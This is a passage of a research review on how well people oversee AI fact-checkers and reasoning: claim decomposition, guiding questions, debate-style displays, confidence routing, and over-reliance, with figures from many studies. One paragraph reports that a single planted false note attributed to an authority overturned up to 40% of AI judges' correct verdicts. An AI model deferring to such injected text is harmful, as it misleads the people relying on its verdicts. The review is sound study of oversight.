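Claims 6 and 7 are false, and claim 1 is true. Across all ten claims, readers who judged the steps were less accurate than verdict-only readers on true claims (63% against 75%) and slightly more accurate on false ones (69% against 66%). They answered "false" more often, whatever the AI had said. He and colleagues don't discuss this pattern. The gain on claim 6 may therefore come from readers being more willing to reject claims, with little improvement in telling good advice from bad.

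We would expect this if readers required every part to hold, since three parts give them three chances to find a reason for doubt. It would also explain the result on claim 1, where the AI had wrongly rejected two sub-facts and the reader had to overrule it on both. To catch the AI's errors on claims 6 and 7, a reader needed to find only one false sub-fact that the AI had accepted. One weakness of this explanation is that readers who also rated documents did worse on true and false claims alike. Someone could test it using the participants' answers to the sub-facts, which He and colleagues have published.

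One claim also accounts for most of the accuracy lost on the seven claims the AI got right. It concerned the war service of Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief. The documents did not settle one of its three sub-facts, but the official answer and the AI's verdict were both "true". Eventually, 80% of the verdict-only readers agreed, compared with 50% of those who judged the steps. But a reader who had looked at the unsupported sub-fact had good reason to hesitate, and the final screen did not offer "uncertain". A checker with a "not enough information" label would arguably have used it here. Without this claim, the gap in overall accuracy between the two groups shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.8.

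On the averages alone, the plain verdict is better than having readers judge the steps at any realistic level of AI accuracy, because readers who judged the steps caught no more errors and overturned more correct verdicts. Judging the steps first would be better than only seeing them if the AI were right less than about 62% of the time. The experiment included only three AI errors, so a different choice of claims could easily change both conclusions.

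### Readers who judged the steps well

He and colleagues then split the readers who had judged steps, including those who rated documents, in half by how accurately they had judged the sub-facts. The more accurate half scored 70% on the whole claims, and the other half scored 58%. The researchers infer from this that a stepwise check works when people give the steps proper attention.

That may be true, but the experiment didn't randomize how well readers judged the steps. People who are careful, or who read encyclopedia articles quickly, will do better on both the steps and the claims, and they would probably do better with a plain verdict too. The half who judged the steps better scored 70%, about the same as the 71% for the entire verdict-only group, which included careless readers. A fair comparison would measure skill before the task, then compare good readers in one format with good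 readers in the other.

The detailed results also don't support the idea that careful step-checking exposes the AI's mistakes. The half of readers who did better on the steps were more willing to take correct advice (RAIR 0.59 against 0.41), so they under-relied on the AI less. Their RSR was practically the same as the other half's (0.56 against 0.55), so there is no sign that skill at the steps protected them from giving up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

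Part of the difficulty is that readers were less accurate on the steps than the AI, which answered 26 of the 30 sub-facts correctly (87%), while readers averaged 73%. At that rate, a reader whose errors were independent would get all three answers right only 39% of the time. When readers are less reliable than the AI, asking them for three judgements creates many disagreements in which the AI is right.

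### What the experiment left out

The experiment's largest omission is that participants never saw a decomposition that lacked a necessary sub-question or included one based on a misreading of the claim. The researchers sampled 40 claims, half of which the AI had got wrong, and kept the 15 whose decompositions an author judged correct. They chose the final ten from those.

Such errors are common in practice. When Pan and colleagues examined 300 claims that ProgramFC had got wrong, the program was faulty in 29% of the cases that needed two steps of reasoning and in 77% of those that needed four. One claim was that Emery, a ghost town, is near the city that lies close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up which city is near Emery and which city is near the turnpike, then checked whether those two cities were near each other. An overseer could confirm every answer and still reach the wrong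 verdict. If the experiment had included faulty steps, judging steps one at a time might have done even worse. Or readers might have noticed the faulty steps and benefited in a way the experiment couldn't measure.

The claims were also unusually easy to split. Each was a string of largely independent facts, so the sub-questions could come straight from the wording. ProgramFC's original generator did poorly on a claim as simple as "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", which requires asking when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Unlike the claim about the swimming pool, none of the ten claims depended on an unstated premise or on why somebody did something.

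He and colleagues collected their data in January 2024, and both models are long out of date. A current checker would make fewer mistakes on such claims. Its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, so the figures for catching errors may not apply to it.

The participants were crowdworkers, most with little or no experience of fact-checking. Everyone received £4 plus 5p for each correct answer, although some versions of the task involved much more work. A professional with a reputation at stake might use the steps differently. The researchers excluded anyone who switched from agreeing with the AI to the opposite answer three or more times. They took this as a sign of carelessness, but a reader who noticed a flaw in the AI's steps would also switch.

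### Laying out steps so that errors are easier to find

A second experiment had a more encouraging result, though it made a different comparison. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check worked solutions to school maths problems. Everyone saw the reasoning step by step. One group read it as plain text, and the others used one of three interactive versions, which showed the steps as highlighted text, as lines of simplified computer code, or as a graph with arrows from each quantity to the results that depend on it. All three interactive versions had a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps.

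| | Plain text | Highlighted text | Code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the solution correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Identified the wrong step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive versions beat plain text on the first two measures. They did not differ significantly from one another in judging solutions, and no pairwise difference in time was significant.

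The first row is weak evidence because each student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one, so someone who marked everything wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment also provides little evidence of how often a layout leads people to reject good work. The second row is better evidence because students had to identify the faulty step. Zhou and colleagues also print the same test statistic, to two decimal places, for accuracy, for finding the wrong step and for time. At least two of the three are presumably copying errors, although the separate pairwise tests still favour the interactive versions.

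Several differences could explain why these students benefited and He and colleagues' readers did not. Zhou and colleagues' baseline already included the steps, so they tested how to display a decomposition, not whether having one helps. Their students had to name the faulty step, whereas He and colleagues' readers had to give a verdict on the whole claim. The students could also check each step with arithmetic they had known for years, using numbers on the same screen. He and colleagues' readers had three Wikipedia excerpts, chosen by keyword, which might not have contained the answer.

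The high rate of errors probably matters too, since people find more mistakes when nearly everything contains one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the AI's reasoning as a graph helped even when the AI was wrong on only 5 of 15 puzzles. The 204 participants answered each puzzle, read the same GPT-5.4 reasoning as either a graph or text with headings, and answered again. On hard verbal logic puzzles, the graph cut the share of wrong AI answers that people followed by 20 percentage points and raised the share they corrected by 18. On easy ones, it made no reliable difference.

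On visual puzzles, in which people had to complete a pattern of shapes, the graph made them worse at checking the AI's answers. The share of the AI's errors that they corrected fell by 23 points, and the share of its correct answers that they rejected rose by 19 points. They also spent 28 seconds on each puzzle instead of 37. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the graph fits the material. Each box in a logic puzzle's graph is an inference that readers can check against the text, but the boxes for a visual puzzle describe shapes in words, which readers have to translate back into the picture.

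A further analysis suggests that the benefit on verbal puzzles went mainly to people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. Across both kinds of puzzle, the graph also made these people more likely to reject correct answers. Users found the graph less satisfying than text on the verbal puzzles, where it worked better, and more satisfying on the visual puzzles, where it worked worse. A developer who chose a layout by asking users would therefore have picked the wrong one for both kinds of puzzle.

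## Questions written to guide a person's own research

In the experiments on step-by-step checking, readers used only what was on the screen. An overseer can also use sub-questions to guide their own search for evidence with a search engine. In a 2020 experiment, questions with the answers filled in made people more accurate. A more demanding experiment, published in 2026, supplied only the questions and found no benefit.

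### Briefs with the answers filled in

In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) gave people a QABrief, a few questions and answers to read before they checked a claim. For the claim that the University of Wisconsin–Madison had more or less invented Social Security, the questions were what social security is, when Franklin Roosevelt introduced it, and who invented it. The last answer named political scientists at the university who had developed a 1934 proposal for a federal pension plan.

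Crowdworkers wrote briefs, made up of questions and answers, for 6,897 claims. Some read a professional fact-checker's article on each claim, then wrote questions that retraced the fact-checker's investigation. Others answered the questions from the web, with fact-checking sites blocked. Fan and colleagues used these briefs to train a model that wrote its own questions and drew each answer from the top search result.

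In the test, crowdworkers judged 500 claims as true, false or in between, and the researchers compared their verdicts with professionals'. Everyone had a search bar, and some also had a brief. With QABriefs, accuracy was 10% higher than with the search bar alone, and the time per claim fell from 8.8 minutes to about 7. Graduate students who volunteered to check 100 of the claims had a smaller gain in accuracy, 4%, and took about 20% less time. They spent twice as long on each claim as the crowdworkers and were more accurate to begin with. Fan and colleagues don't claim that briefs would help professionals, who spend between 15 minutes and a day on a claim.

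The human-written briefs helped most, but their writers, like Chen and colleagues' freelancers, had a finished fact-check to work from. That advantage can't fully explain why briefs helped, because the model's briefs also helped more than the search bar, and the model had no fact-check to read. A single Wikipedia passage about the claim did not raise accuracy, but one passage is a weak comparison for a set of answered questions.

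About 45% of the crowdworkers who had a human-written brief never used the search bar, although people who didn't search were less accurate. An overseer who reads only the brief depends entirely on its answers. Fan and colleagues did not test what people do when one of those answers is wrong.

### What journalists thought of the questions

*Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) describes a checker built around a similar decomposition. GPT-4o writes ten yes-or-no questions about a claim, five assuming it is true and five assuming it is false. For the claim that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying federal COVID unemployment benefits, one question in the first set is whether it was the last, and one in the second is whether records show another state starting later. The system searches the web for each question,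 answers yes, no or unverified, and uses the counts of these answers to choose one of six labels.

The researchers showed the output for five claims to 103 journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience. The journalists rated the questions higher than any other part of the output, with an average of 3.86 on a five-point scale. The answers and their evidence averaged 3.65. The journalists worried most about how the system chose its sources and whether those sources were biased.

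These are journalists' opinions about the output. There was no comparison group, and nobody had to find a mistake. The experiment with graphs of AI reasoning showed that opinions can be a poor guide to how well people find mistakes. Only 67% of the journalists found the AI's summary factually aligned with one by a human fact-checker, but 81% found it at least as credible and rigorous, so some must have found a summary credible even though its facts didn't match.

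### Six questions and twenty minutes

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran the experiment closest to an overseer's job. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first said how likely each of a question's two possible answers was. Next, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave their final probabilities.

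GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives an example. The task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose the first, on the grounds that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Its guiding questions were, in short:

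1. What exactly does *klaku* mean? (high priority)
2. What exactly does *krixa* mean? (high priority)
3. Is the opening phrase a correct translation of "At the funeral, I"? (medium)
4. Is the closing phrase a correct translation of "can only"? (medium)
5. Is there a more accurate translation than either option? (low)
6. Could idioms or nuances affect the translation? (low)

The first four questions retrace GPT-4's argument. The third and fourth concern words that both options share, so they are unlikely to help anyone choose between the options. The fifth can't help, since participants had to pick one of the two. The researchers had told GPT-4 to include only questions whose answers could determine which option was right, and to cover anything important that its answer had left out.

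The guiding questions did not improve accuracy:

| | Accuracy with questions | Accuracy without | Final probability for the right answer, with questions | Final probability, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (106 people) | 73% | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| First wave (67) | 72% | 74% | 74% | 79% |
| Second wave (39) | 75% | 74% | 79% | 78% |

(The probabilities are converted from average log odds, the scale Recchia and colleagues used in their analysis.) Neither difference was statistically significant overall. The spread of scores suggests that the true effect on accuracy is between a loss of about three points and a gain of about one. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for questions like these.

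Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Participants in both groups scored slightly lower after about 16 hours of research each, so they introduced at least as many errors as they fixed.

Ten more people did the task without seeing GPT-4's answers or questions. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those in the main experiment. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may move everyone's scores closer to the AI's own, which would help weak participants and hold back strong ones. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

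### Why the first wave did worse

In the first wave, people with guiding questions were significantly less accurate than people without them, by about one question in 48. The difference disappeared in the second wave, but Recchia and colleagues had changed several things between the waves. They added $15 for each correct answer to the flat fee per question. They also let participants stop once further research seemed pointless, or continue past 20 minutes, instead of requiring them to spend any spare time verifying claims in GPT-4's answer.

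The timer may also have mattered. In the first wave, participants started it before opening the question, so reading six extra questions used up research time, while in the second they started it after reading everything. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, and so could chance, since the second wave had only 39 people.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that the guiding questions gave people more to think about and led some to work through the list mechanically. People had 20 minutes for six questions, or just over three minutes each, which is little time to learn a rule of evidence law.

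### More confident after research, even when the AI was wrong

The most worrying result is that participants in both groups became, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even on the questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

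Several participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI. One wrote that no information had "specifically disputed" its answer, so it must be correct. Another, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A third researched every guiding question, reasoning that if one answer didn't fit, GPT-4 might be wrong. All the answers fitted, even though GPT-4 was wrong. The procedure was sensible for a decomposed check, but the questions didn't lead to the flaw.

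It can be reasonable to become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose research exposes a fifth of the AI's errors and never casts doubt on a correct answer. Someone who is 75% sure of the AI's answer and finds nothing against it should become 79% sure (0.75 ÷ 0.95), while someone who finds a flaw should drop to 0%. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 63% (0.8 × 79%). In the experiment it rose, so people gave too much weight to what they found or failed to find.

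Bias is a plausible reason, but the web may also mislead people on the same questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. A comparison with people who researched those questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would help separate the two explanations.

The guiding questions affected people's confidence in an unhelpful way. People who had the questions moved less towards GPT-4's correct answers than people who didn't, while both groups moved towards its wrong answers by about the same amount.

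In *What's the Difference? (2026)*, people who diagnosed themselves with an AI's help became more confident when it agreed with them. When it disagreed, their confidence barely fell, although many switched to its diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort, and researching a legal question takes a lot of effort.

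Handing the research to another AI wouldn't necessarily help. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges that gather their own evidence. A single false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Some judges stopped gathering evidence at the first sign that the note was right, while others reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

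### How good the questions were

For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experts chose 39% of them. Among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, they chose an average of 55%.

Every list contained at least one useful question, but four of the 12 lists contained only one. Someone who had time to pursue only two of the six questions on one of those four lists, and picked them at random, would miss the useful one two times in three. The experts approved 10 of the 18 questions on surgery but only 4 of the 18 on Lojban. These ratings are predictions, since nobody measured whether participants who followed the approved questions did better.

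To write the questions, GPT-4 had to find the weak points in an answer it had just got wrong, and it probably still lacked the information it needed to get the answer right. A current model would write better questions but might have the same difficulty with the errors it still makes.

Recchia and colleagues found their null result with simple methods on questions with two possible answers, and they write that the results "say little" about the wider prospects for overseeing advanced AI. They did not test longer debates between AI systems, for example. They also expect that confirmation bias may be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate, such as when the judges are experts.

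### An earlier success, reconsidered

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an influential earlier study, had given more reason for optimism. In it, people answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. One set of questions came from specialised exams (MMLU). The other (QuALITY) was about stories of around 5,000 words, too long to read in full in the five minutes allowed per question.

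| | People alone | AI alone, best method | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Story questions | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

The participants credited some of their success to a kind of decomposition. They asked the AI for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question, and turned each possible answer into a separate true-or-false question. But Bowman and colleagues counted only four people's results for each task, because they excluded one person from each who had outscored the AI without its help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which real overseers don't.

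Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people sent more messages on exam questions when their final answer was wrong (5.6 on average) than when it was right (4.5). A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Each exam question had four options. If people knew the answers to 43% of them and guessed the rest, they would score 57% alone. If instead of guessing they took the answer of an AI that was right 57% of the time, as this one was when asked directly, they would score

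0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

This matches the observed 75.4% without anyone having to detect an error. It assumes that people can tell which questions they know the answers to, and that the AI is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the ones they do. There would be no benefit if the AI knew everything its overseer knows.

The transcripts alone can't confirm this explanation. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. The explanation also doesn't account for the gain on the story questions, where conversation length made no difference. On those questions, people asked the AI for quotations and looked them up in the text. They could check its answers in seconds, which Recchia and colleagues' freelancers mostly couldn't do.

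Recchia and colleagues also tested the participants' strategies in a preliminary experiment. They advised 192 people to ask GPT-3.5 for specific facts and to test each option separately, then gave each person four questions, one of which the AI had answered incorrectly. People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for the AI alone. When the AI's original answer was wrong, people answered correctly in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). In 20 of those 72, the AI had switched to the correct answer on its own. In most of the others, people had noticed the AI contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from several replies.

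Half of these participants first read the AI's arguments for both options. They were more accurate than the others on the questions the AI got wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. Arguments for both sides had also helped people resist ChatGPT's errors in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

### What separates the results

Fan and colleagues' briefs differ from Recchia and colleagues' guiding questions in several ways, so the two experiments can't show which difference mattered most.

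Supplying the answers saves the overseer most of the work. Fan and colleagues' crowdworkers needed about seven minutes in total, while Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had to find an answer to each question before the question was useful. But supplied answers bring back the risk of over-reliance, as shown by the crowdworkers who never searched. A reasonable compromise would be to supply each answer with a quotation that the overseer can look up.

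Fan and colleagues' participants also had no AI verdict to argue for or against. A participant in Bowman and colleagues' study described the advantage of this, writing that asking for facts first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". In the study by He and colleagues, however, readers judged every claim before seeing the AI's verdict and still gained nothing from the sub-questions, so holding back the verdict is not enough by itself.

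*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 961 people. One group explored evidence with an AI tool that could split a claim into sub-questions and find evidence for each, but gave no verdict. Another group received a verdict with supporting evidence. Both groups became much more accurate than people who had read unrelated news. Ten days later, without the AI, neither group did better than the news readers on new claims.

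A third group, who did their own searches with only general advice on checking claims, did much better on the new claims. The researchers added this group in a later phase, so it may have differed from the others in ways besides the task. If the result holds, guiding questions may help people check a particular claim without teaching them what to ask about other claims.

The source of the questions probably matters too. Fan and colleagues' best questions came from people with hindsight, which someone overseeing a new claim doesn't have. GPT-4's questions mostly followed its own argument. Altoe and colleagues' method is to write half the questions as if the claim were false, which would ensure that some go beyond that argument. A template such as PICO might do the same, because it doesn't depend on the AI's answer. No study has tested whether either approach helps people catch errors.

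A good question doesn't help someone who can't recognise the answer. Most people can understand a page about who designed Social Security, but a non-expert may learn nothing from a page about Lojban grammar or an exception to the hearsay rule. Recchia and colleagues also had an AI system split such questions into facts, search for evidence on each and combine the results. This system did no better than a model that answered directly. Few of their freelancers had worked in law or medicine, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a lawyer or a surgeon would have handled the same six questions.

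## Nine versions of an AI fact-checking assistant compared

Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of an AI fact-checking assistant that differed in how much of its work people saw. Every version split a sentence into claims and checked each one. The version that helped most showed only search results and quotations, without the claims, the reasoning or the verdict.

### Inside the assistant

The researchers trained the assistant, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on fact-checks written by people. In their example, a chatbot explaining why some lakes are green says of phosphorus and nitrogen, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The assistant explains its rating of each claim in such a sentence, citing quotations that must match the search results word for word. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

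The assistant ran 50 times on each sentence. On average, about 33 runs followed the required format and counted towards its confidence score. Each run rated the sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the score was the share of valid runs that gave the more common rating, so it could range from 50% to 100%. For example, if 33 valid runs split 20 to 13, the score would be 61%.

People saw the output of only one run. A second model, trained on people's preferences between fact-checks, chose the run it predicted they would like best from those that agreed with the majority. In the example, the overseer would read a well-presented case for one verdict when 13 of the 33 runs had reached a different one. Only the confidence score, if it was displayed, would show how divided the runs were.

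### Sending people the sentences the AI was least sure of

The test used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority view served as the correct answer. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) calls this arrangement a sandwich because the assistant is a better fact-checker than the ordinary raters but a worse one than the experts. The experts' answers let the researchers see when the raters adopt the assistant's errors.

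In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences by searching the web without AI help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or so ratings for each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI alone scored 87.7%. The scoring counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

People could still improve accuracy on sentences where the AI's runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used people's majority rating for these 280 sentences and the AI's answer for the other 1,638. This method, called routing by model confidence, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

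People got about 200 of the 280 sentences routed to them right, and the AI got about 169 right, so routing corrected a net 30 or so, which is 1.6% of the 1,918 sentences. Routing also used people's time efficiently, since the 15% of sentences they checked contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors. But the other 125 errors were in sentences that no person checked, so even if people had judged all 280 perfectly, the combined system would have scored only 93.5%.

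The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. But any threshold in a range below 74% beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

### What people saw, and how well they did

In the next round, the researchers compared ten separate groups of raters, one without help and nine with different versions of the assistant. One version showed only search results, and another added the selected quotations. Six others showed combinations of reasoning, judgements and confidence scores. The last was a small debate, in which raters saw one complete case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Every version with AI help included warnings that the information could be misleading.

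These are the results for individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, for some of the versions:

| What people saw | Accuracy, all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 84–86% | about 45% |
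| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | – | – |

(One caption gives 69.3% for people without help, but the two figures beside it in the table fit 67.3%. The "about 45%" is implied by the other results, and the 84–86% also covers the version with a confidence score added.)

Only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly. People who saw them were not shown the AI's verdict, but they did better than people without help when the verdict was right and not detectably worse when it was wrong. People who saw the reasoning and judgements did better still when the AI was right, but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this. People who saw judgements and a confidence score without the reasoning also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong, though the drop was smaller.

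The winning version's advantage over no help has a p-value of 0.023, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because this version was one of nine. If none of them made any difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one result that strong. However, the pattern fits earlier experiments. Si and colleagues' participants also caught more errors with passages than with an explanation, and Warren and colleagues found that people used evidence in more of their decisions than they used explanations.

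The debate version led to little over-reliance but low overall accuracy, much as arguments for and against had done in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides. The debate version also had twice as much text as the next longest, so some people may have stopped reading.

In a further comparison, people earned double their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among those without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI had wrong from about 61% to 67%. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements still did much worse on these sentences than those without help. With the bonus, people who saw the quotations were no longer significantly more accurate than those without help (72.4% against 68.9%).

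All nine versions made people slower. Search results alone took the longest, perhaps because people had to read through them to find the relevant parts. Si and colleagues found that explanations saved time compared with reading passages, but Jain and colleagues compared their versions with people who did their own research and could stop whenever they liked.

### When the persuasive version would win

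A more accurate AI would change the ranking. Based on the figures in the table, people who see reasoning and judgements would do better overall than people who see only quotations if the AI were right more than about 77% of the time.

But at that level of accuracy, 77%, the AI alone would do better than people shown either the quotations or the reasoning and judgements, since both groups would score about 76%. Jain and colleagues also found that, on sentences where the AI was more confident, people did better with some of the fuller versions than with the quotations, but the AI alone did better than people with any version. An organisation that tested displays on every sentence could therefore pick one that works best on the sentences where human checking is least needed.

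### What this says about splitting a claim

The assistant's claims appeared only as part of its reasoning, so no group saw the split into claims by itself. To isolate its effect, the researchers would have needed a version that listed the claims with the relevant quotations under each, but no explanation or verdict. They could then have compared it with the same quotations in a single list.

The closest comparison adds the claims and their explanations to the quotations but leaves out the judgements. This made no significant difference, and the estimate is slightly lower than for quotations alone. An explanation of why a claim is accurate largely reveals the verdict, so a persuasive argument could have cancelled any benefit from the split. In the study by He and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer to each step likewise made readers less likely to stick with a correct view.

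People who saw only the quotations may still have benefited from decomposition, because the assistant had searched for evidence on each claim separately. This could have turned up pages that a search on the whole sentence would have missed. Jain and colleagues did not test quotations found by searching on the whole sentence, so their results are compatible with decomposition being useful for finding evidence but unhelpful, or even harmful, for presenting conclusions.

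There was also less to split up in this task than in a political claim or a medical question, because a sentence like the one about algae makes a single claim. The raters weren't asked to judge claims one at a time, so the experiment is better evidence about reading an AI's decomposition than about working through one.

### A wrong verdict can rest on sound evidence

Jain and colleagues note a limitation in their measure of over-reliance. They sorted sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, not by whether each step leading to it was sound. The assistant may sometimes have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. People who saw only the quotations could then have reached the right answer by trusting them.

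The checker in the swimming pool example made this kind of mistake, since both of its documents were genuine. A reader who sees only quotations from them can still notice the dates, but adding the verdict "true" and a fluent explanation gives that reader a reason to stop looking.

This kind of error was probably common among the 280 sentences. A confidence of 62% or less means that at least 38% of the valid runs reached the opposite verdict, so the available evidence often allowed either reading. When the AI is wrong with 95% confidence, however, nearly all its runs agree, perhaps because every search leads to the same mistaken page. A quotation from that page would mislead people too. The experiment found that quotations did no detectable harm on sentences where the AI was unsure, but this may not hold for errors it makes confidently.

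A better measure would score the evidence, the reasoning about each claim and the verdict separately. It would also catch cases where the verdict is right but the evidence for it is poor. This experiment counts approving such a verdict as a success, although an overseer checking the work properly should have objected.

### Practised raters gained nothing from the evidence

The researchers then combined their two best ideas. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and people with search results and quotations rated the rest. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, their majority vote was right on 84.5%, and the combined system reached 91.3%. The combined system was more accurate than the AI alone, people alone, or routing sentences to people without help.

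To collect enough ratings, however, the researchers had reopened the study to everyone who had taken part before. Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice. They ran a later round with the same pool of people, who by then had more experience of this task and of similar ones for other teams, and this time included a group without help:

| Who rated the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
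|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| First round, no help | 89.3% |
| Reopened study, search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Later round, no help | 90.3% |
| Later round, search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Later round, reasoning and judgements | 89.3% |
| Later round, reasoning, judgements and confidence | 88.9% |

Across all the sentences, individual raters without help now scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer gave individual raters a significant advantage. The fullest version of the assistant made individual raters less accurate. On the 280 sentences, those who saw the reasoning, judgements and confidence score were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those without help.

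The 91.3% figure still fairly describes what the arrangement achieved, but the later round gives little reason to credit the quotations for it. The later majorities also used fewer ratings per sentence (3.6 on average), which may explain why none of them reached 91.3%. In any case, the gain took a lot of work, roughly 100 hours for 280 sentences at about 15 ratings an hour and five or six ratings per sentence. With that work, the system got about 69 more sentences right than the AI alone.

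Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, and say the best form of help shifts over time. This is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign how much practice people got, and those who were good at the task or enjoyed it may have been more likely to return. Either way, a display that helps newcomers may be useless or harmful to an experienced team, and developers who test it only once, on new recruits, won't detect this.

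The kind of practice may matter too. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real. In each session, participants discussed some items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged new ones alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21% on the items they discussed, but by the fourth week their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

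That decline appeared only in tests taken straight after a conversation. When Rani and colleagues measured unaided accuracy before the conversations, they found no significant change, so people had not clearly lost a skill, but they hadn't gained one either. Many of Jain and colleagues' raters had practised by doing their own research. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, too, the people who did their own searches later did better on new claims.

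### Routing on other tasks

Routing works only if the confidence score picks out the AI's errors and people do better than the AI on the cases it picks out. Both conditions held in Jain and colleagues' study, but they held less fully in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a later project that Jain led. This later study compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 members of the public on questions about science, facts on the web, long stories and deception. The researchers set the confidence thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on a separate set of 952 questions, which avoids the weakness in the earlier study.

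The AI alone scored 68.9%, and routing raised this to 69.3%, a net gain of about four questions. The study was far too small to establish a difference of that size. On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and most people were right, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. But the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the questions about deception, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

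People also did poorly on the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, scoring 28.4% to the AI's 37.7%. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The 5.3-point rise on questions it had answered wrongly was not significant. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

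One part of this test, factual questions that require a web search, resembles ordinary claim checking. The AI scored 86.7% on these questions, and people's majority answer scored 69.4%. People did well when a single search could find the answer, while the AI was good at questions that needed several facts in sequence. Assigning some questions to people or the AI using a score based on question type might therefore work better than using the AI's confidence, though Xu and colleagues did not test such a score.

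Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky are more positive about routing in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). In their online fact-checking experiment, the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing which cases to hand over, because showing the prediction added almost nothing.

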